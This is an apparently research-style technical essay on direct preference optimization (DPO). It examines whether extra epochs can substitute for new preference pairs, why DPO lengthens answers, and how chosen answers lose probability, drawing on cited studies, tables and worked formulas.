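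The learning-rate schedule also matters. If the rate rises for the first tenth of the run and then falls linearly to zero, its average is half the peak, so a run held at the peak throughout would reach the same summed learning rate in half as many updates. The schedule also stretches with the planned length of the run, as Zephyr's did, so the first epoch of a three-epoch run has a summed learning rate about 50% higher than that of a complete one-epoch run with the same peak. A checkpoint saved after the first of three epochs may therefore have declined already, even if a one-epoch run would not have.

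A smaller β lets the later updates move the model further, so a developer who halves β and keeps the number of epochs the same may train well past the peak.

These trade-offs may partly explain why, in the Qwen3 study by Mahadik and colleagues, the best Dolci setting for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models was the worst of the nine compared on UltraFeedback. All the runs lasted one epoch, but an epoch took about 2,000 updates on Dolci and only about 480 on UltraFeedback. A shorter run would need a higher learning rate to reach the same total. The best settings on UltraFeedback reached the highest rate tried there, 4 × 10⁻⁶, while the larger models did best on Dolci at lower rates. Differences in the content of the datasets could also have contributed.

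Research papers still often treat the number of epochs as a standard setting. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) uses two epochs in batches of 32, in what it calls the standard DPO pipeline. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) uses one epoch in batches of 128. On the same dataset, the two-epoch recipe makes eight times as many updates. Its peak learning rate is 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the one-epoch recipes use between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the rates do little to offset the difference.

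Short trial runs on the actual model and dataset are a better guide than a number of epochs taken from other work. In the Qwen3 study, the ranking of settings after 600 updates on Dolci, about 30% of the run, correlated with the final ranking at between 0.63 for the largest model and 0.90 for the second smallest. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the leading setting at that stage also finished best, while the setting that had worked best for the 1.7-billion-parameter model finished worst.

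## Can more epochs replace more unique pairs?

Extra epochs can replace new preference pairs only while the model can still learn from the old ones. No published DPO experiment appears to measure how many new pairs an extra epoch can replace. The closest evidence comes from datasets that repeat prompts but vary the answers, and most of it favours collecting new prompts.

### What a fixed budget buys

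Suppose a developer can train on at most 60,000 pairs, counting repeats. The developer could make one pass over 60,000 pairs with different prompts, three passes over 20,000 pairs, or one pass over 20,000 prompts with three different pairs each. With batches of 32, every plan takes 1,875 updates and so needs about the same compute, but the data costs differ.

| Plan | Prompts | Labels | Answers | Updates |
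|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 pairs, one epoch | 60,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 | 1,875 |
| 20,000 pairs, three epochs | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 1,875 |
| 20,000 prompts with three pairs each, one epoch | 20,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 to 120,000 | 1,875 |

The last row has a range because pairs can share answers. Three pairs can require as few as three answers to a prompt, or as many as six if they share none.

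Using the same answers in several pairs saves work, but it makes the labels partly redundant. A consistent judge who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Three comparisons among three answers therefore have only six possible outcomes, compared with eight for three unrelated comparisons. Four answers give six comparisons, and only 24 of the 64 possible outcomes are consistent.

Training for three epochs on 20,000 pairs requires the fewest labels, but the extra passes add no new judgments. Labeling three pairs per prompt adds judgments, but only about the same 20,000 prompts. Labeling pairs for new prompts adds judgments about new situations, which matters because users will ask the model things that are not in the dataset.

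The choice between repeating pairs and collecting new ones also depends on the cost of labeling. Repetition looks attractive when experts have to compare long answers by hand, because labels then account for most of the cost. The case for it is weaker when an AI judge scores each answer separately, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback, because scoring four answers to a prompt gives six pairs at no extra labeling cost.

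### New prompts or more pairs per prompt?

While developing Tülu 3, the Allen Institute for AI enlarged a preference dataset in two ways. In one experiment, every added pair had a new prompt, and scores on several benchmarks rose noticeably as the dataset grew.

In the other experiment, the developers kept UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts and made more pairs from the four existing answers to each, expanding the dataset to 180,000 pairs and then to 383,000. The average score with 383,000 pairs was about the same as with 64,000. Scores fell slightly on DROP (reading comprehension), GSM8K (school mathematics) and AlpacaEval. The developers concluded that finding unique prompts and mixing them well was more worthwhile.

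If the number of epochs was the same throughout, training on the largest dataset took six times as many updates as training on the smallest, and the extra training might explain the slight declines. But adding new prompts would also have increased the number of updates, and scores rose in that experiment. This suggests that the content of the added pairs mattered, although the comparison is imperfect because the two experiments used different data.

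The UltraFeedback experiment is also a rather harsh test of using several pairs per prompt. Its 383,000 pairs amount to almost exactly six per prompt, which is every possible pairing of the four answers. The added pairs therefore contained few new answers and many overlapping labels. Cui and colleagues counted only about 340,000 pairs on the same prompts. The other 43,000 or so could be pairs of answers with tied scores, which would make their labels arbitrary.

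Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, got a similar result with new answers to existing prompts. Its Ling team sampled the answers at different temperatures, which control how random the output is, and added them to its DPO data. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports that performance declined slightly and recommends favoring diverse and unique prompts. The paper gives no figures for this experiment, so it is hard to tell whether the decline was larger than the noise.

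The Tülu 3 and Ling experiments repeated prompts, not preference pairs. More training on the same pairs can help more than those results suggest if the model has not finished learning from them. Zephyr, for example, gained from training for three epochs on UltraFeedback.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, instead found that, with a limited amount of human annotation, more answers to fewer prompts worked better than fewer answers to more prompts. The results may be compatible, because a developer who starts with few labels faces a different choice from one who already has 64,000 prompts with four scored answers each. Their work still favors a varied set of prompts, since the models' final performance rose roughly in line with a measure of prompt diversity that the researchers devised.

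The model may also have seen a prompt in SFT. Tülu 3 compared such prompts with prompts from the same sources that were not used in SFT, and the unused prompts did slightly better. Even so, about half of the pairs in the final mix for the 8-billion-parameter model reused SFT prompts, because combining old and new prompts gave the best results.

### When new pairs add little

New pairs do not always help, as the Olmo 3 experiments showed. Tülu 3's developers had earlier generated preference data for mathematics and coding, but neither set improved the skill it targeted, and both slightly lowered the average score.

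*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist misleading arguments, with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of a dataset. As pairs were added, the share of correct answers that the model abandoned under pressure soon stopped falling, but the model kept getting less willing to accept valid corrections. A dataset that also rewarded accepting valid corrections produced slower but more balanced progress.

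The choice of prompts can matter more than their number. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's preferences vary across pairs of answers to the same prompt. They proved that a prompt with low variance can produce only a small DPO gradient, so training on it changes the model little. On UltraFeedback, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on the full dataset.

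That tenth is roughly 6,400 prompts. Ten passes over them would take as many updates as one pass over the full dataset, so this subset is a natural place to test repetition. Repeating a high-variance subset could also be risky, because a wrong label moves the model further when the prompt has a large gradient.

### Very small datasets

With only a few dozen pairs, an epoch is so short that it may take several to change the model noticeably. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from their first three lines. The chosen answer in each pair was Shakespeare's continuation, and the rejected one was generated by the model.

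They scored the results with chrF, which measures how closely the characters in a text match those in a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows three ways of building the pairs.

| Prompts for DPO | Pairs | Score before DPO | Best score | Epoch of best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnets already used in SFT | 97 | 41.75 | 41.94 | 2 |
| 65 sonnets left out of SFT | 65 | 41.46 | 41.74 | 4 |
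| The same 65 sonnets, up to five rejected answers each | 325 | 41.46 | 41.46 | 0 |

Using five times as many pairs on the same prompts brought no gain. Feng and Yang attribute this to the extra pairs reinforcing a narrow set of prompts and making training unstable. All the pairs for a sonnet also shared the same chosen answer, so the model saw each of Shakespeare's continuations about five times in a single epoch.

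Another possible explanation is the number of updates. In batches of 8, one epoch on 325 pairs takes 41 updates, while four epochs on 65 pairs take about 36. If Feng and Yang scored the model only at the end of each epoch, the first score for the larger dataset came after more training than the best score for the smaller one. The larger dataset might have helped briefly during its first epoch, before they scored the model.

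The gains from DPO are tiny. When Feng and Yang sampled repeatedly from one SFT checkpoint, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.28, as large as the biggest gain. They also picked the best of several epochs using a development set of 12 sonnets, which makes it more likely that the chosen epoch scored well by chance.

The 65 new sonnets were arguably more useful as SFT data than as DPO data. The model trained on only half of the sonnets in SFT reached 41.74 after four epochs of DPO on the other half, while the model trained on all of them in SFT scored 41.75 before any DPO. When good answers are very scarce, training a model to imitate them may be better than pairing them with bad ones for DPO.

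### When does a narrow target justify many passes?

Training for many epochs is easier to justify when the model has to learn a single rule. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) used DPO to give Qwen3-8B arbitrary favourites. They showed the model four or five items, such as a dolphin, broccoli, a bolt cutter and an accordion, and trained it to pick one particular item whenever it appeared. They trained a separate set of adapters for each of 50 favourites, for six epochs each.

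On 160 test prompts with unfamiliar alternatives, the models picked their favourite 88% of the time on average, up from 27% before training, so the rule had carried over to new lists. The result does not show that six epochs were necessary, because without scores from earlier epochs it is unclear when the models learned the rule.

Repetition was also mostly a convenience in this case. Choosing three alternatives from 500 background words gives more than 20 million possible lists, and a program can label all of them without error. A developer with a rule like this can train on new pairs for as long as needed.

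Feng and Yang's other task had even fewer possible answers. Their model had to decide whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing, with the correct label as the chosen answer and the incorrect one as the rejected. They used about 283,000 pairs. Without SFT, accuracy was highest after seven epochs of DPO, or roughly 15,500 updates. With nine epochs of SFT first, it was highest after five epochs of DPO.

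Those results show that long training does not always hurt a classifier, but they are weak evidence that it helps much. The best run with DPO reached 90.05%, against 89.87% for SFT alone, and Feng and Yang ran each setting only once. As with the verdicts about chatbot advertisements, the pairs covered every valid answer, which leaves little room for drift.

A narrow target may need few unique examples. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, trained models to choose actions that matched a stated value, such as caution or risk-taking. Accuracy gains began to level off after about 1,000 examples. They used a supervised loss, though, so a DPO developer can't use this figure to decide when to stop collecting pairs.

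The more serious objection to many passes is that a narrow test can miss changes elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues asked 20 of their models to solve programming problems and to use their favourite word when naming variables. The models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments than when they used other words. Models trained to avoid a word wrote longer programs with more comments when they used it. The training data contained nothing about programming, and a test of word choice alone would not have revealed the change.

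Jiang and colleagues did not vary the number of epochs, so the side effect may have already been present after the first, but it still matters when deciding how many to run. Held-out accuracy is a reasonable guide if the model will only classify questions or predict verdicts. If people will also use it as a general assistant, it also needs testing on unrelated tasks after each additional epoch.

### Rotating pairs between epochs

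A developer can show a different pair for the same prompt in each epoch instead of repeating one pair. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches directly in *MedicalDPO*, although with medical images rather than text. Their models take a CT scan, which shows anatomy, and produce a PET image, which shows metabolic activity.

For each CT scan, the researchers generated 20 PET images and compared them with the real one. They kept up to four pairs in which one image was better than the other on all four measures. One version of the training used the same pair for a scan in every epoch, while the other switched to a different pair each epoch if the scan had more than one. Both used one pair per scan per epoch, so the number of updates was the same.

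The researchers tested this on two existing image models, BBDM and CPDM. The table gives the mean absolute error of the PET images after four epochs (lower is better).

| Model | Before DPO | Fixed pair | Rotating pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBDM | 711 | 626 | 617 |
| CPDM | 751 | 712 | 727 |

Rotation was slightly better for BBDM and slightly worse for CPDM. Each difference was in the same direction for all three random seeds, but the seeds appear to have changed only the sampling of test images, not the training, so another training run might reverse either result.

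The comparison nearly isolates the effect of repeating a pair and shows no consistent harm. For CPDM, scans had an average of 3.8 pairs, so rotation avoided most exact repeats over four epochs, yet the fixed pair did better, possibly because the additional pairs were less informative. They came from at most two good and two bad images per scan, so rotation also repeated individual images.

Another reason to be careful about applying this to language models is that Zhang and colleagues combined DPO with the original training objective, which kept pulling the model toward the real PET images. When they removed that objective, DPO made both models much worse than they had been at the start. The added objective may have suppressed damage that repeated pairs would otherwise have caused.

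### Writing new answers to old prompts

A more ambitious option is to have the model write new answers between rounds of training. This keeps the prompts but replaces at least one answer in each pair, so the comparisons reflect what the model does now. Old rejected answers may contain mistakes the model no longer makes.

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) creates new preference pairs without new labels. The chosen answer comes from an SFT dataset, and the rejected one is the model's own answer to the same prompt. The loss has the same form as DPO's. After each round, the updated model generates new answers, which become the rejected answers for the next round.

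*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced self-play fine-tuning and compared it with training for longer on the first set of model-generated responses. Extra epochs in the first round never raised the model's performance to the level it reached in the second round, which used newly generated responses.

*IRIS* (2026), which proposes a related self-play method, reports scores for the same comparison. With fixed attempts, the average benchmark score levelled off near 42.1 after five epochs. With new attempts, a second round of only two epochs reached 43.1. The gap was especially large on school mathematics and on a test of following precise instructions. The second round started from the model trained in the first, so that model had trained for more than two epochs in total. But the score with fixed attempts had already stopped rising,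 so a few more epochs would probably not have closed the gap.

These experiments are the best evidence that new comparisons can achieve something that repetition cannot, but they do not prove that the new answers account for the whole gain. SPIN also replaces the reference model after each round, which resets every margin to zero, so even the old pairs would move the model strongly again. IRIS adjusts another setting of its loss between rounds. A run that resets the reference model but keeps the old answers would show how much of the gain comes from the new answers.

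New answers bring diminishing returns too. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) applies self-play to writing spreadsheet formulas from plain-English descriptions. On its main test, the share of formulas that exactly matched the reference rose by 2.4, 1.6 and 0.8 percentage points over the first three additional rounds, reaching 74.9%, and then levelled off. As the model's attempts approach the quality of the reference answers, there is less difference to learn from.

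In ordinary DPO, a person or an AI judge has to compare the new answers, so each round takes more work than another epoch on old pairs. The judge can also prefer the model's answer to the old chosen one, whereas self-play always treats the old chosen answer as better.

Tülu 3 tested new answers generated in a single round, using prompts from UltraFeedback and two other datasets. A newer set of models wrote the answers, and an AI judge scored them. Training on the new pairs gave better results than training on the original ones. The prompts were the same, so a developer who has run out of prompts can still improve a dataset by replacing its answers. The experiment changed both the answers and the judge, so it does not show which mattered more.

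### Why repetition in supervised training is different

The strongest recent case for repetition comes from SFT. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate long worked solutions, most of which came from a stronger model. They kept the number of updates at 51,200 while varying the balance between unique examples and epochs, which is the kind of experiment that is missing for DPO. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on two years of a mathematics competition and a set of graduate-level science questions.

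| Epochs | Unique examples | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

For every model, even 128 passes over 400 examples beat a single pass over 51,200. The researchers had chosen the learning rate that worked best for the single-pass run, so the comparison did not favour repetition. Accuracy stopped improving at about the time the models could reproduce their training examples almost perfectly, and the smallest model's accuracy then fell steeply. Loss on held-out examples kept rising while accuracy improved, much as it did in the UltraFeedback runs by Barla and colleagues.

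Part of the gain came from models learning to finish their answers. Kopiczko and colleagues started from models with no instruction training and cut off any answer longer than 30,000 tokens. Olmo 3 completed 24% of its answers after one epoch on 51,200 examples, and about 89% after 32 epochs on a smaller set. A model that starts DPO has normally been through SFT and already knows how to end an answer, so it has little to gain in this way.

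The result doesn't hold for all supervised training either. In Feng and Yang's Quora task, two epochs on 283,000 examples gave an F1 score (a measure of classification quality) of 86.2, while twenty epochs on a tenth of the data gave about 82.9, with roughly 4,400 updates in each run. Unlike a long solution, a yes-or-no label leaves the model very little to learn on a second pass, and a preference label is closer to a yes-or-no label.

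Evidence from pretraining applies even less directly to DPO. The Ling team trained its largest model on 9 trillion tokens of text and removed duplicate samples when it changed the mixture. Other developers increase the share of their best text near the end of pretraining, which can mean repeating it. In both cases, the model learns to predict every token of a large, varied collection, most of which it cannot memorize. A preference dataset is thousands of times smaller and much easier to fit.

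Once the model has fitted the data, SFT keeps raising the probability of a good answer toward 1, which leaves less for other answers. DPO, however, can keep widening the gap between the two answers in a pair while poor answers outside the pair gain probability.

For the same reason, developers cannot use the stopping rule that worked in SFT, training until the model has memorized its examples. The closest measure of memorization in DPO is preference accuracy, and Zephyr's was almost perfect while its chat scores could still improve.

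## Does repeated data make answers longer?

DPO often makes a model's answers longer, and the growth can continue into later epochs. But the growth starts well before training repeats any pair. No published experiment shows that repeating pairs lengthens answers more than training on new pairs for the same number of updates.

### The two-epoch run on dialogue data

Park and colleagues were the first to study length in DPO. They trained Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters on two human preference datasets, one of chatbot dialogues and one of Reddit post summaries. They then sampled answers to 256 held-out prompts.

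People slightly favored longer answers in both datasets. In the dialogue data, chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. For the summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data, a far larger increase than these differences would suggest. Smaller values of β led to longer answers.

The extra text was not always useful. In one dialogue, a user asked whether anyone can drive a rental truck. The SFT model answered "No." The DPO model wrote a rambling paragraph that suggested buying a driver's manual and ended with a remark about plastic packaging. Park and colleagues picked this example to show the problem, so it is not typical.

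In the original DPO experiments on this dialogue data, the win rate stopped improving within a few hundred updates. To find out why, Park and colleagues trained two models for two epochs at β = 0.1, one with standard DPO and one with a length penalty.

With standard DPO, answers became almost twice as long as the SFT model's within the first 10% of the first epoch. The win rate was highest at that point, but length and KL divergence kept rising through both epochs. The dataset has about 161,000 pairs, so a tenth of an epoch is about 126 updates at a batch size of 128. The learning rate was still rising then, since it took 150 updates to reach its peak.

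With the penalty, answers grew little in length early in training, and the win rate improved steadily through both epochs. The run finished with a higher win rate than the standard run, answers about half as long, and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

Both runs repeated the same pairs and made the same number of updates. Repetition therefore does not always lengthen answers or stop a model from improving, although this compares only two runs. The penalty's strength is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as 0.1 per token, ten times the highest value in its main comparison of dialogue models.

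### When the judge prefers long answers

Park and colleagues suspect that the early peak occurred because the model quickly learned to write more and GPT-4, the judge, favored longer answers. On this account, standard DPO exploits length and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers, while the penalty lets the model learn them.

In earlier work on 13-billion-parameter models, win rates judged by GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in an answer. Better models may also write more, so the correlation alone does not prove that GPT-4 favors longer answers. If it does favor them, the win rate at the early peak overstates the gain in quality. The same concern applies to Zephyr's higher AlpacaEval win rate after three epochs, because that version of the test did not correct for length.

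AlpacaEval 2, a later version, reports a length-controlled win rate, which is statistically adjusted to reduce the advantage of long answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared training on pairs labeled by GPT-4o with training on pairs where the larger model's answer was always labeled better. Training on GPT-4o's labels produced answers about 200 characters longer and a low AlpacaEval 2 score. The paper attributes the low score to the length correction. An AI judge can introduce a length bias through the training labels, and the evaluation can miss it if a second judge has the same bias.

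### How a small bias grows

A four-token difference in length between chosen and rejected answers is enough to make answers start growing longer. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyze a simplified model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of its features. They show that, at the first update, DPO starts to learn any feature whose average differs between chosen and rejected answers, even if the feature is unrelated to quality.

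If length is the only feature, and Δ is the number of tokens by which the chosen answer is longer, their equations give length a weight of

$$\theta = \frac{2}{\beta} \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta]}{\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]}$$

If Δ has an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 100, and β is 0.1, the weight is about 0.008 per token. At that weight, an answer with 100 extra tokens becomes 2.2 times as likely relative to a shorter one, and an answer with 300 extra tokens about 11 times as likely.

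Moya and colleagues stress that more pairs from the same source do not remove the bias, because the averages in the formula stay the same. Repeating every pair equally often doesn't change those averages either. In this model, extra epochs and new pairs both bring the weight closer to the same value. The analysis assumes small margins, so it describes early training better than the later stages of a long run.

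Another cause is that DPO sums an answer's log-ratio over its tokens, so a longer answer contributes more terms. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.05 in both answers of a pair. A chosen answer of 200 tokens then has a log-ratio of 10, and a rejected answer of 100 tokens has one of 5. At β = 0.1, the margin is 0.5, which comes entirely from the difference in length. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that this makes DPO overestimate the reward of long chosen answers and underestimate that of short ones.

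Lu and colleagues tested the effect of length on two subsets of 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The chosen answer was always longer in the first subset and always shorter in the second. Models trained with DPO averaged 51.0 on five benchmarks with the first subset, but only 40.6 with the second. When Lu and colleagues changed DPO to compare equal numbers of tokens from both answers in each pair, the average for the second subset was 49.7. Most of the damage therefore came from how DPO handles the difference in length, rather than from poor content in the short answers.

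### Length and reward outside the training data

Park and colleagues also found little or no correlation between implicit reward and length on the answers in the dataset. On answers that the trained models wrote, however, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in reward. The researchers conclude that the models extrapolate from short answers, so the reward keeps rising for answers longer than those in the data, where there are no labels to correct it.

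Some of this correlation would appear even without a learned preference for length. When a model samples an answer, the expected log-ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative, so the total tends to grow with length. If the log-ratio averages 0.1 per token, a 100-token answer has a total of about 10 and a 200-token answer about 20. The result is consistent with Park and colleagues' explanation but doesn't prove it.

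In their 2024 study of summaries, Rafailov and colleagues fitted a similar regression for each model size and checkpoint:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \gamma\,|y| + \varepsilon$$

Here |*y*| is the length of the model's summary for a held-out prompt, γ is the fitted effect of each token, and ε is the part that length does not explain. Length explained much more of the variation in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones. It also explained more when the KL budget was small. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference model, relies more on simple features such as length.

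This is compatible with the finding that a small β, which allows more drift, leads to longer answers, because the regression measures the share of the variation in reward that length explains, not how long the answers are. A loosely constrained model can write longer answers while other features account for more of its reward.

The same study found that the length penalty did not prevent overoptimization. With the penalty, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate still fell at high KL divergences, and the decline may have been worse. At low KL divergences, the penalized model had a lower win rate than the standard one, but a higher win rate after a correction for length. Length is therefore only part of overoptimization, and the steady improvement seen in the penalized dialogue model does not occur on every task.

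### Growth over several epochs

Besides the two-epoch dialogue run, the most direct evidence on length by epoch comes from Lu and colleagues. They trained Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter SFT model, on UltraFeedback and measured the length of its answers to AlpacaEval 2 prompts over three epochs. The answers kept getting longer, from an average of 262 tokens before DPO to 372 after it, an increase of 42%.

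When Lu and colleagues also updated the reference model during training, the average answer reached 400 tokens. Replacing the reference model gives the old pairs their full weight again, as in self-play fine-tuning. So answer length seems to depend on how strongly each pair still affects the model, as well as how often training uses it.

Answers can grow almost as much in a single epoch. In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained six models on UltraFeedback for one epoch, or about 1,900 updates with a batch size of 32. The table gives the average number of tokens in the models' answers to AlpacaEval 2 prompts. The "base" models had previously undergone only SFT, while the chat and instruct models had also undergone their developers' preference training.

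| Starting model | Before DPO | After one epoch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B base | 220 | 266 | +21% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 452 | 487 | +8% |
| Llama 3 8B base | 167 | 235 | +41% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 326 | 393 | +21% |
| Qwen2 7B base | 173 | 204 | +18% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 373 | 437 | +17% |

How much answers lengthen also depends on the test. On MT-Bench, the answers of Qwen2 7B Instruct shortened from 359 to 321 tokens. Lu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same preference data and found no growth, with answers averaging 421 tokens before DPO and 422 after. The two studies report different lengths for this model's answers before DPO, so the answers were probably generated with different settings. Still, the number of epochs poorly predicts how much longer answers will become.

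Answer length can keep changing quickly late in an epoch even when the pairs are new. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about stories from memory. The rejected answers were longer than the chosen ones in at least 98% of pairs, so standard DPO shortened the model's answers from 28 words to 15. Their variant swaps the chosen and rejected labels when the rejected answer is factually correct, as it was in about two thirds of the pairs. With this variant, the answers grew to 200 words halfway through the only epoch and 382 by the end.

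The learning rate was constant, so the model trained as much in the second half of the epoch as in the first, all on pairs it had not yet seen. But much of the late growth in length was repetition. At the end, 14% of answers ran to the length limit, up from 2.8% halfway through, typically because the model gave its answer and then kept repeating a sentence.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) come closest to comparing repeated pairs with new ones in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model for one epoch on pairs ranked by GPT-4, which lengthened its answers from 1,376 to 2,058 characters. They then trained it either for up to two more epochs on the same pairs or for two more rounds on new pairs. For the new pairs, the latest model wrote the answers and a reward model picked the better one.

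Repeating the old pairs brought no significant gain in the length-controlled win rate. With new pairs and no length penalty, that win rate rose to 45.5%, but the answers grew to about 5,600 characters, four times their original length, so answers can grow this long without repeated pairs. This comparison can't isolate the effect of repetition, however, because the rounds with new pairs also replaced the reference model and used a different source of labels.

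None of these studies compares answer length after the same number of updates on repeated and fresh data, which would settle the question. The longer answers in later epochs could therefore be due entirely to the additional updates.

### Penalties and normalization

The penalty that Park and colleagues propose subtracts a fixed amount α from the reward for every token. After the same derivation as for ordinary DPO, the loss on a pair with margin *m* becomes

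$$-\log \sigma\big(m + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

The penalty has a plus sign because the added term already lowers the loss when the chosen answer is longer, so the pair changes the model less. With α = 0.01, the pair's initial weight falls from 0.5 to 0.27 if the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer, and rises to 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter.

On both of Park and colleagues' main datasets, the length penalty made answers much shorter without a statistically significant change in the win rate. Loosely constrained models with the penalty wrote answers about as long as those of strictly constrained models without it, but their win rates were nearly 20% better on dialogue and nearly 15% better on summaries. They also had a higher KL divergence from the reference model, so length is not just a proxy for KL divergence.

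Length-normalized DPO, the version used for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, removes the spurious margin in the example where every token gained 0.05, because both answers average 0.05 per token. Lu and colleagues tested a version that multiplies these averages by the mean length of the two answers, which keeps the margins on roughly the same scale as in ordinary DPO. They also proposed SamPO, which sums over an equal number of tokens drawn at random from each answer. The table shows their results for Tülu 2 on AlpacaEval 2.

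| Training | Tokens per answer | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 262 | 10.0% |
| DPO | 372 | 15.0% |
| DPO with a length penalty | 250 | 13.4% |
| Length-normalized DPO | 283 | 14.5% |
| SamPO | 339 | 17.6% |

Normalization removed about four fifths of the growth in answer length. Its win rate was close to that of ordinary DPO, and with 805 prompts, a half-point difference could easily be noise. SamPO had a higher win rate but removed only about a third of the growth.

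The penalty is less reliable than this table suggests. When Lu and colleagues tried it on the dialogue data, answers averaged 246 tokens, compared with 250 for standard DPO. They may have used a weaker penalty than Park and colleagues did.

Length normalization can also make answers too short when a method drops the reference model. SimPO, which scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, produced dialogue answers of only about 15 tokens in the same experiments. In one case, it replaced an offer to send some links with "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the SFT model's 79% of the time, so the judge does not always favor longer answers.

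Liu, Bai and colleagues propose LD-DPO, which reduces the influence of the extra tokens in the longer answer. It counts tokens in full up to the length of the shorter answer and multiplies the log-probabilities of the rest by a factor between 0 and 1. In all six of their models, AlpacaEval 2 answers were 8% to 39% shorter after LD-DPO than after DPO, and slightly shorter than before training. LD-DPO also had the highest length-controlled win rate of the methods they compared. Part of that lead may come from tuning, because they tried ten values of the factor and kept the best one for each model.

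Changing the data is another option. In their survey of DPO, Liu and colleagues describe a method that adds length instructions to the prompts so that the model learns to follow them. Moya and colleagues propose adding pairs of equally good answers that differ in features such as length, and labeling one answer in each pair as preferred at random. In the one-feature example, adding one such pair for each original pair, with the same spread of lengths, would halve the weight on length.

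Limiting answer length matters most when training continues for several rounds. In the iterative experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model, adding a length penalty from the second round onward kept answers at about 2,000 characters. The length-controlled win rate reached 50.5%, five percentage points higher than without the penalty.

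## Does repeated data make the preferred answers less likely?

DPO often makes the chosen answers less likely than they were before training. This decline begins in the first epoch, before any pair has been repeated, and can continue for several epochs. Some decline can occur even as the model's answers improve. How much harm it does depends largely on which answers become more likely instead.

### How the loss can fall while both answers lose

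Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one −110, and training moves them to −120 and −170. At β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are −2 and −6, so the margin is 4 and the loss on the pair falls from 0.693 to 0.018. Yet the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 20, which makes it *e*<sup>20</sup>, or about 485 million, times less likely.

That figure makes the change look worse than it is. If the answer has 100 tokens, the typical probability of each token has fallen from 0.37 to 0.30. The model would almost never have written this exact answer anyway, so what it writes instead matters more.

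Lowering the rejected answer's probability is also the easier way to widen the log-probability gap between the two answers. If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.5, training can at most double it, which adds 0.69 to the gap. Making the rejected answer ten times less likely adds 2.3, and training can do that repeatedly. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes a similar point about the outsized influence of the rejected answer. If the two answers' combined probability falls, the total probability of all other answers must rise by the same amount.

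A theoretical result suggests that the DPO loss itself makes preferred answers less likely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach et al., 2026) shows that the loss also follows from a version of the RLHF problem in which the penalty for departing from the reference model covers only answers in the dataset. At that version's optimum, every answer in the dataset, chosen or rejected, has at most 1/*e* (about 37%) of its probability under the reference model. The result requires some answer outside the dataset to have at least as high a reward as the best answer in it, which is likely when the dataset has only two answers per prompt. However, the result applies only to the optimum and doesn't describe how the probabilities change during training.

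### Why similar answers fall together

Razin and colleagues observed the "No" over "Never" example of likelihood displacement in one of several experiments where a model had to agree or disagree with a statement in one word. They first trained each model for one epoch to imitate the chosen words, then ran DPO on a single prompt, so every update after the first repeated the same pair. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

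| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | "yes" and similar variants |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

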